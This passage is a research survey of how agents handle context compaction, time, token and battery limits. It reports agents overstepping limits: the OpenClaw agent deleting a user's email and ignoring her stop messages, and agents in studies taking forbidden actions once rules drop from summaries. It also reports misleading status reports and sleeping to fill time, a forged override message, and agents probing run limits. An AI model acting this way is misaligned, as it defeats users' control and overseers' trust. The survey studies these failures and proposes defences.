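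Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads in each layer. Every key and every value consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. The total is about 0.33 MB per token, while the token's text takes up only a few bytes. A context of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, and a million tokens need 328 GB. Many data-centre graphics processors have 80 GB of memory, so the 128,000-token context fills about half of one, not counting the model itself. Repeated tool calls filled this memory in Zhou and colleagues' attack.

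The processor also has to read all the stored keys and values to generate each new token. If it reads 3,000 GB a second, reading 42 GB takes 14 ms per token, which adds 14 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens.

Designers already reduce this storage by having heads share keys and values. If each of the model's 64 heads had its own set, instead of sharing 8 sets, the 42 GB would become 336 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers software that manages this storage much as an operating system manages virtual memory, to avoid wasting space between conversations. But the storage still grows with every token, so a company that runs agents has a reason to shorten their contexts even when the window has room left.

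### Truncation, files and compaction

Truncation deletes text without replacing it. If the software removes the oldest messages first, the user's original instruction is usually among the first removed.

A more selective version removes only old tool results. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. It keeps the latest exchange and the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool results, and replaces each older result with a note that the content was removed. The tool's name and the agent's request remain, so the agent can see that it once opened a particular file and can open it again.

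Another approach is to keep large items in files and let the agent fetch the parts it needs. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's notes on an agent for use inside a company, describes how this works:

1. If a message or tool result is longer than 10,000 tokens, the software stores it as a file and puts only the first 1,000 tokens in the window.
2. The agent can read chosen lines of the file or search it for a phrase.
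3. After every message, the software tells the agent how many tokens it has used, how many remain, and which parts of which files it has already read.

An agent with 10,000 tokens left can then start work on a 15,000-token file that would otherwise not fit. But it has to know what to look for, and an agent that no longer has a rule in its context has no particular reason to search a file for that rule.

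With compaction, the software checks after each turn whether the tokens in use have reached a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the window. If they have, it starts a new context containing the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the model's summary of the work so far and a request to continue. It discards the old history or, as in the developer's notes, saves it as a file.

The next compaction summarises a history that begins with the first summary, so anything the first summary left out can appear in the second only if the agent has found it again or the user has repeated it.

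Salle and colleagues compared five versions of compaction in the same agent software. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from their behaviour, or train small language models. No version clearly beat an ordinary summary. On the research papers, saving the full history to a file, which in principle loses nothing, made little difference to two models' scores and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. When a smaller model wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Each task was run only twice, so small differences could be due to chance.

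These tasks suit compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. Compaction is less suited to an agent that takes instructions from a user all afternoon, because many of those instructions exist only in the conversation.

### Does a long context do harm before it is full?

Anthropic warns that recall declines as the token count grows, which suggests that agents should get worse well before the context window fills up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found this in long searches for information. Four leading models gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, long before their context windows were full. Methods that kept the context shorter helped because the models continued searching.

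However, a long context usually comes from a long task, which gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) analysed 914 failed attempts by coding agents and found that the agent kept working without making progress, or spoiled code that had been nearly right, in 64% of the longest quarter of attempts and 22% of the shortest quarter. But an agent that is stuck also takes longer, so these problems may have made the attempts long.

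*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effect of the number of steps from that of the number of tokens by padding or compressing the context in tasks of up to 32 steps. With the natural context, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding lowered success overall but did not significantly change the rate of decline. Compressing the context increased the drop in odds to about 50% per doubling. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

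Two other results suggest that context length alone does limited harm to recent models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) added unrelated puzzles to a set of puzzles, which lengthened the context from about 99,000 tokens to 791,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant. The shorter context was already long, so this doesn't show whether the first 99,000 tokens had lowered accuracy. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, with no measurable effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, reproduced papers much better when compaction came later.

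*Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, seems to show breakdowns that were not caused by running out of memory. Agents typically misread their situation, for instance by assuming that an order had already arrived, and then went off on tangents or abandoned the business. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, and most agents stopped making progress well after it was full.

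This is good evidence that filling the window does not cause sudden failure, but weaker evidence against a slower effect, because an agent keeps working without part of its history long after its window fills. The models are also old. Even so, an operator could not have predicted well from the fill level alone when these agents would fail.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using on her Mac mini, had begun deleting her email. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

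The real inbox was much larger. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

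The explanation is Yue's own, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records. She was not certain of every detail. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

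The agent's own account doesn't establish whether it still had the instruction to wait for approval. When Yue later asked whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This seems to contradict her explanation, but her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have given the same answer even if the original had been lost.

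Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after the stop messages, which were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. All her messages contained other words, which might be why none of them worked. The article also says she gave the original order only in the chat, not in OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction.

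If the problem depended on the size of the inbox, her weeks of testing could not have revealed it. Engineers missed a similar problem with the Mars rover Spirit because their rehearsals started with too few files to exhaust its memory.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the incident. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete messages, and an instruction to suggest deletions but not carry them out. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them.

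The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, but an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context.

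### The Missing Boundary experiments

Sessions that lose an instruction may differ from the others in further ways. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, dealt with this by controlling what the agent lost. They varied three factors:

- Goal pressure adds urgency, such as an approaching release time, without changing what the agent is allowed to do.
- Constraint degradation replaces the conversation with a summary that keeps the goal and the progress so far but leaves out the prohibitions.
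- Unsafe opportunity gives the agent a tool that works but that it has no permission to use. A permitted way to proceed always remains open.

The study tested five models on 16 kinds of work, including email, refunds and database maintenance, in 1,800 runs using only simulated tools. A run counted as a loss of control only if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect. Planning a forbidden action, or attempting one that was blocked, did not count.

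In one task, the agent had to investigate a failed software release and prepare to restore the previous version. The operator told it not to carry out the restoration, and to report to the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, and a tool for restoring the old version then became available. One model asked the release owner what to do when its summary included the full instruction, but restored the old version itself when the summary left out the prohibition.

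The first experiment used six kinds of work and all eight combinations of the factors, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure, so each row covers 300 runs.

| Prohibitions in context | Forbidden action available | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

An agent can't take an action that isn't available, so the two zeros follow from the design. The informative comparison is between 9% and 55%.

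The second experiment tested agents on ten new kinds of work. In every run, the pressure was high, the prohibitions were missing and a forbidden action was available. Agents took unauthorised actions in 62% of 250 runs. When Ying and colleagues repeated all 250 runs with the original prohibitions in place, the figure fell to 0%. Together with the 9% in the first experiment, this result shows that intact instructions prevent most violations but not always all.

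The last experiment used four of the ten kinds of work to test whether compaction itself was the cause. Agents with the full history caused no unauthorised effects in 100 runs, and neither did agents with a summary that kept the prohibitions. When the summary omitted the prohibitions, the rate was 87%. This is higher than 62% because the researchers chose kinds of work that had already produced high rates.

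Goal pressure mattered much less. When the prohibitions were missing and a forbidden action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%. The effect ranged from a 27-point increase for GPT-5.6 Luna to a 7-point decrease for MiniMax M2.7. Each model had only 30 runs at each pressure level, and the combined increase is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

The models also differed in how they behaved without the prohibitions. In the ten new kinds of work, violation rates ranged from 30% to 92%, depending on the model. Given the same incomplete summary of an online abuse case, one model asked a manager for approval while another suspended five accounts. The agents' status messages stayed confident and on topic, so they would have given an operator little warning. In one run, the agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next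 turn.

These experiments show what can happen when a constraint disappears, but not how often one does, because the researchers removed the constraints deliberately. Their summaries also drew attention to the forbidden action, for instance by mentioning that a direct rollback was available. The same kind of summary did no harm when it included the prohibition, but a less suggestive summary without it might have led to fewer violations.

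### How often real summaries lose an instruction

Several studies have let a model write the summary and then checked what survived. The results vary enormously.

| Study | Instructions tested | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions inserted into long conversations | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions from real software issues | At most 29% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating, first summary | About 69% |
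| Salle and colleagues | Instructions in real coding sessions | 81% |

Wang and colleagues mostly used small or freely downloadable models, and built many of their conversations by joining separate chats on similar topics. They usually stated the instruction once, at the start, 100,000 tokens before the summary. When the models had only 10,000 tokens to summarise, they kept the instruction up to about 90% of the time in one group of conversations. Calling the instruction an important constraint helped, but the models still didn't keep it reliably.

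Salle and colleagues used 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, so their 81% figure is more relevant to current practice, though another model judging the same summaries put it at about 75%. The average is also misleading, because summaries lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent can't continue without knowing the goal but can work without knowing about a prohibition until it is about to break it.

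The loss grew with repeated compaction. When agents rebuilt programs, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints. The number omitted varied widely by model, from about half a rule per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the models that compacted most often also wrote the least complete summaries, some of the growth may come from the mix of models rather than from repeated compaction.

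*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the loss of rules during compaction and how agents behaved afterwards. Seven models had to follow a rule, such as not sending email outside the company, and later received a request that conflicted with it. None broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Other models judged 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where it had been lost and in none of the 18 where it had survived.

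Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which makes them more likely to omit rules. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points but violations of general safety norms by only 6, presumably because the models' training already covers those norms.

Whether an agent breaks the rules can depend more on the model that writes its summaries than on the model that acts on them. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4 wrote them. A developer who switches to a cheaper model only for the summaries may therefore make an agent that otherwise follows the rules less safe.

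Whether an agent loses a constraint depends on whether the instruction is in the part of its context that is removed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, suggests instead that rewriting the context causes the loss and shortening it does not. Its evidence includes an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that experiment kept the original task in the context, so neither could lose the task's rules. In Chen's tests, removing the oldest messages led to more violations (38%) than summarising did (26%), while a method that always kept the first message led to none.

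Combining the two kinds of study gives a rough estimate of how often agents violate a prohibition after compaction. If a summary loses the prohibition 37% of the time, and an agent without the prohibition takes an available forbidden action 62% of the time, the agent will violate it in about 23% of sessions where such an action comes up after one compaction. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often a forbidden action is both available and useful in ordinary work, and the rate across all sessions could be far lower.

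Agents can also break a rule without having lost it. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, the cheating began before the first compaction. An agent may even leave a rule out of its summary because it is already breaking that rule.

### Keeping the instruction or removing the ability

The simplest protection is to keep instructions out of the text that compaction rewrites. Chen stored each rule separately and put it back word for word after every compaction, a method called pinning. The rule took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% for all seven models. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they did not become too cautious. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well when the software preserved that message, but ordinary users often can't edit the system message.

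Wang and colleagues used a small model to identify the instructions worth pinning. It reads each message from the user and copies any lasting instruction into a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. Adding it to the summary raised accuracy on two-choice questions about what the agent should do from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. However, the small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opened.

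Pinned instructions can cause problems if they are never removed. Yue's instruction was supposed to lapse once she gave her approval, but an agent that still had it pinned would keep asking for it. Pinned text can also conflict with newer text. In Chen's tests, a forged operator message cancelling the pinned rules raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced the rate only to 10%. The model receives both the real rule and the false cancellation as text, and has no reliable way to tell which has authority.

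Enforcing permissions outside the model avoids this, because ordinary software decides whether an action can happen. In Ying and colleagues' table, the rows where the forbidden action was unavailable contain only zeros. That was inevitable in the experiment, but a permission system deliberately makes forbidden actions unavailable, without relying on a good summary, a careful model or a truthful message.

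Yue's agent could have used a mail credential that allowed it to read messages but not delete them. The agent would have listed the messages to delete, Yue would have approved the list on a separate screen, and a simple program would have deleted exactly those messages. The restriction has to apply to the account because the agent ran terminal commands, so it might still have been able to delete messages without a "delete" tool.

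This takes work to set up, adds a step for the user and can block legitimate actions that nobody foresaw. It is probably worth doing for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money, because some agents broke rules that were still in their context.

Permissions also work only for rules that software can check. Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating. Disconnecting the network would enforce the ban on internet access, and comparing files would catch much direct copying. The third rule requires an original implementation that doesn't derive from the existing program. Pinning can keep that rule in the agent's context, but a person will still have to read the code to check whether the agent followed it.

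## Experiments on agents short of time, tokens or battery

An agent that still has all its instructions can misjudge how much time or how many tokens it has left. Researchers have tested whether language-model agents can estimate how much work remains, whether they use a stated allowance well, and whether they behave differently as it runs out.

### Working for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to improving a small language model. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and on Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with an instruction to work for a set time, such as a "full" five minutes. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, and requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A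 timer that the agents could not see or change recorded each run, but they could check an ordinary clock at any time.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | factor of 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | factor of 1.77 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | factor of 2.86 |

A 5% margin is strict for short requests, since it allows less than four seconds either way on a request for 75 seconds. About two-thirds of Astra's misses were overruns on the shortest request for a task.

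Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. When asked to work 16 times as long, it worked 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

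A clock helps an agent only if the agent reads it early enough. On the exam questions, Fable did most of its thinking before it first checked the time, and then measured its time from that reading. In one run, it was asked to take 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

Fable ran in Anthropic's agent software and the other two in OpenAI's, so the software might have caused the difference. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's on 34 of the tasks. Fable was on time in only 1 of 98 runs. Astra was on time in 27% of runs, down from 61%, but it still adjusted its working time to the request far more than Fable did. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's drop.

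These percentages would be very different if the requests had been deadlines, because finishing before a deadline is not a fault. Counting every run that ended no more than 5% late, the rates are 66% for Astra, 59% for Fable and 52% for Sol. Fable's 4% therefore does not mean it would miss 96% of deadlines, although this isn't a proper test of deadlines because the instruction was to fill the time.

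### Punctual agents that had stopped working

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also read transcripts to see how the agents used the time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command, which does nothing until a set time has passed. In another 74, the agent re-checked earlier work.

Sleeping was more common among the runs that looked most successful. Astra was on time in 49 of the reviewed runs on tasks other than exam questions. It was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end in 11 of them, re-checking in 24, and sleeping in 14. Fable was on time in four such runs, and all four ended in real work, but that is too few to say much about the model.

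Waiting can be a reasonable response to a badly chosen request. An agent guided by the value of computation should stop once more work would no longer improve the result, and sleeping uses fewer tokens than inventing something to do. But an owner who asked for an hour of work sees a run that lasted an hour, and may assume the agent worked throughout. An agent that finishes in ten minutes would be more useful if it stopped then and reported that it had finished.

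On nearly two-thirds of tasks, an agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and on about a quarter it scored higher. Many of the tasks are marked simply right or wrong, which hides small improvements, and each agent made only one attempt at each length, so chance explains some of the differences. A few tasks did need the extra time. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

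After a run, the agents could estimate well how long it had taken, but only from written evidence. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the full record of its session, including file dates and tool running times. When the researchers removed the time cues and the model's hidden reasoning, the error grew to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Compaction might remove the same cues from a working agent's context, so it would be sensible for the software to restate the elapsed time after each summary.

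### Deadlines measured by the clock

Missing a deadline is usually worse than failing to fill an hour, because it can make the whole task pointless. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to agree on the terms of a job, including salary and holidays. They had no clock, but they knew that each message used up the time it would take to say it aloud at 150 words a minute.

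Two agents running on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were told only the total time. When every message also included the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were about equally good, but agents given the countdown were over six times as likely to accept an offer.

The agents had the skill to negotiate, since they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was a number of messages, from five to nine. Under a time limit, their messages averaged 93 words, or 37 seconds of simulated speech, so even the four-minute limit allowed about six messages. An agent can count the messages in its context, but to track the time, it would have had to count words and convert them into seconds.

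Displaying the time is only a partial remedy, because two-thirds of negotiations with a countdown still failed. Sehgal and colleagues also found that urgent wording could work better than a number, and that telling agents to keep track of the time helped some models and hurt others. The countdown may therefore help partly by drawing attention to the deadline. But repeating the original time limit did not reliably have the same effect, so the information about how much time is left seems to matter too.

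In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set tighter limits on single questions. They measured how long a model took on each question with no limit, then gave it three-quarters of that time and a timer it could check. On three sets of mathematics and science questions, general-purpose models finished on time in 18% to 75% of cases. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8% of the questions in two of the sets. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every question but was still late on two-thirds of the hardest mathematics problems.

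Training helped a small model, Qwen3-8B. It first learned from examples of answers that met a time limit, then practised with a reward for correct answers within the limit, which was larger if the model used more of its time. On the hardest mathematics set, its punctuality rose from 30% to 53%, while its accuracy rose less, from 27% to 33%. Training on the examples alone had raised punctuality to 47%. A reward for using more time might also teach a model to wait once it has the answer, as Astra sometimes did.

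The best choice of model can also depend on how long each action takes. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text adventure games, with an artificial delay after each move. In one game, a medium-sized model outscored two larger ones when there was no delay, because it was faster and could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, every model made a similar number of moves and the largest did best. Someone who chooses an agent based on tests with fast tools may therefore choose the wrong one for slow tools.

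### Estimating the tokens still needed

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell how much of a budget the rest of a task will need. They used box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching for information, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

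The researchers kept the estimates separate from the work, because making an estimate also uses tokens:

1. They let the agent carry out the whole task and recorded every step and its cost.
2. They gave the same model the record up to a certain turn, along with the tokens used so far and the budget.
3. They asked it for a lower and an upper bound on the tokens still needed, or the answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget.
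4. They repeated this for the other turns and compared each answer with what had actually happened.

For a run that succeeded, the score rewards a narrow range that contains the right number. If *R* is the number of tokens actually needed, a range that contains *R* scores

1 − (width of the range ÷ *R*)

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses *R* scores zero. If the agent needed 1,000 more tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. An estimate of 600 to 900 scores nothing because it is too low, and so does one of 500 to 1,600 because it is too vague to be useful.

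The ranges usually missed the true figure. Even for the best combination of model and task, they contained it only about half the time, and for several combinations they did so less than a fifth of the time. The models that were best at a task were not always the best at estimating the resources it would need. On the search questions, Opus answered the most correctly, at 76%, but its ranges contained the true figure 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet.

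Lin and colleagues also found that estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still expected to succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

A simple calculation can sometimes predict resource use as well as the agent does. If a warehouse business has spent $200,000 in four of its twelve turns, a program can assume that it will spend another $400,000 in the remaining eight. The agents mostly beat this method at predicting storage needs, but often did no better at predicting costs. A developer could run this calculation alongside the agent and investigate when the two disagree.

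Lin and colleagues also trained a small model to make estimates for the puzzles. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 26% to about 90%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since half the test runs could still succeed, so part of the improvement probably came from learning the required answer format. Its ranges improved less, containing the right number 47% of the time, up from 11%. When the researchers trained models on one task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so a company would probably have to train an estimator on its own kind of work.

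### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

Even late warnings can save some tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

The overall savings conceal large differences between tasks. Each range below covers the five models.

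| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | Checks that wrongly said "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzles | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Software repairs | 7–51% | 0% |
| Simulated warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Much of the saving, and almost all of the false alarms, came from the warehouse task. It has no natural success or failure, so the researchers attached targets and budgets to recorded runs and made half of the targets unreachable. The false-alarm rates for this task also seem to be calculated over all checks, including those on failed runs, so the rate on successful runs alone could be about twice as high. The software repairs are more encouraging, with useful savings and no false alarms, but each model had only 18 to 40 failed repairs.

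The figure of 1.6 to 4.2 points is harder to verify, because the published tables give false alarms per check instead of successes lost. The two can differ greatly, since a single false alarm ends the run. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a run with 12 checks would have a 22% chance of being stopped by one. False alarms probably cluster in the same few runs, which would make the loss smaller. A designer could also reduce the loss by requiring two warnings in a row before stopping.

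Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what else the tokens could be used for. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, each run uses 10,000 tokens and 40 runs fail. Early stopping saves half the tokens on the failures, or 200,000, but loses three successes. If other tasks of the same kind are waiting, the saved tokens are enough for 20 more runs, of which about 11 should succeed. If there are no other tasks, the owner saves the price of 200,000 tokens and gets three fewer successful results.

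### Showing agents their remaining tool calls

An agent can also waste a budget by leaving most of it unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could make up to 100 calls to each tool. After every result, one version of the agent also saw how many calls it had used and how many remained.

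The display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of questions. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one difficult set were as follows.

| Calls allowed per tool | Count shown | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
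| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

An agent shown the count and limited to 10 calls did as well as one without the count that was allowed 100, at about two-thirds of the cost. It cost about 30% more than an agent with the same 10-call limit but no count. The count made the agent use its allowance better, though not more sparingly.

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches, because the agent usually stopped long before either limit. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it judged its answer good enough or had got stuck. Fable similarly returned early from long requests.

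The count came with advice on how to behave at different budget levels and a reminder to make the best use of the remaining resources, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the count itself. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants better answers, since the count and the added instructions are both easy to include.

### Too much time, too few tokens

*AgentTime* also asked each agent to predict how long a task would take, then timed a separate run with no limit. Sol's predictions were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. Sol typically predicted three times as long as it needed. The study that found agents underestimate the tokens they need differs from this one in almost every respect, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

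| | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Minutes for the whole task | Mostly tokens still needed |
| Time of the question | Before the task | At successive turns |
| Form of answer | One number | A range or "impossible" |
| Stated limit | None | A fixed budget |
| Comparison | A separate run | The same recorded run |
| Reasoning setting | Maximum | Low or none |
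| Models | Three from two companies | Five older ones from four companies |

Both results could be true of a single agent, because running time depends on the number of tokens and on how fast the model produces them. Suppose an agent expects to write 60,000 tokens at 20 a second, which would take 50 minutes, but it writes 90,000 at 80 a second and finishes in under 19 minutes. It has underestimated the tokens by a third but, because it was wrong about its speed, overestimated the time by a factor of 2.7.

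Agents might misjudge their speed because most of the text they learn from describes how long people take, but they do not simply copy human times. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 (an earlier version of Fable 5.1) predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol predicted about three times as long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say their experiments cannot show where the estimates come from.

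The form of the question may also lower token estimates. An agent that has 1,000 tokens left in its budget and expects to need 1,500 is supposed to answer "impossible" instead of giving a number, so the remaining numerical answers will tend to be low. This can't be the whole explanation, since Lin and colleagues also found underestimates in a pilot study that asked for a single number.

The timing of the question doesn't explain the difference on its own either, because the models in the pilot study underestimated their total tokens even before they started. The remaining possible explanations are the models, the tasks, the reasoning settings and the difference between estimating tokens and estimating minutes. Neither study asked the same agent to estimate both tokens and minutes on the same task, which would be the obvious next experiment.

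Until somebody does it, a developer who needs a token budget should not derive it from an agent's prediction of its running time.

### A robot with a low battery

Much less evidence exists about agents that control battery-powered machines. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner and gave it office errands, such as delivering butter. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the best models scored 40%, compared with an average of 95% for people. In the best-known incident, which was not part of the scored test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot when the battery ran low and the charging dock did not work. After repeated attempts to dock, the model wrote pages of theatrical text about an existential crisis.

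This was one episode with an old model, and newer models did not repeat the breakdown when Andon Labs tested them with a low battery. The text resembled comic stories about malfunctioning robots, which were presumably in the model's training data, so it is weak evidence of anything like distress. The practical problem for an operator was that the model had no useful plan for a broken dock, such as stopping to save charge and asking someone for help.

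Andon Labs then tested whether a low battery would lead newer models to give away private information. The robot could get help with charging in return for a picture of an open laptop's screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was.

These disclosures may have had nothing to do with the battery. The picture was blurred, and Andon Labs thought Opus might not have realised that it showed anything confidential. Models that interpret images poorly could make the same mistake on a full charge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the request many times at high and low charge, using a screen that the model is known to be able to read.

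### Does scarcity make agents break rules?

A larger study suggests that pressure can make agents break rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The permitted tool kept failing while messages added pressure, such as an approaching deadline, a shortage of money or a loss of computing resources. On average, models used the forbidden tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure and about 19% without pressure. Rates under pressure ranged from about 11% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

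The average doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because some of the messages threatened the agent itself or told it that nobody was watching. An agent whose permitted tool fails repeatedly also has more chances to try the forbidden one, so part of the increase may come from repetition. The tasks were simulated, and the models are now old.

*The Missing Boundary*, by contrast, found that goal pressure alone had little effect. The most important difference may be that its agents always had a permitted way to proceed, which lets an agent short of time follow the rule and still finish. In *PropensityBench*, following the rule meant failing the task. If this explanation is right, an agent is more likely to break a rule when a shortage blocks every permitted route than when it only makes the work urgent. Researchers could test this by repeating the *PropensityBench* scenarios with a permitted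 tool that works slowly instead of failing.

Agents may also try to find out about a limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents (believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs) that used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. They stress that returning early or sleeping is not evidence that an agent is evading its monitors. Hiding the limits might discourage such probing, but it would also stop agents planning within them.

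## What operators and users notice, and how many machines one person can supervise

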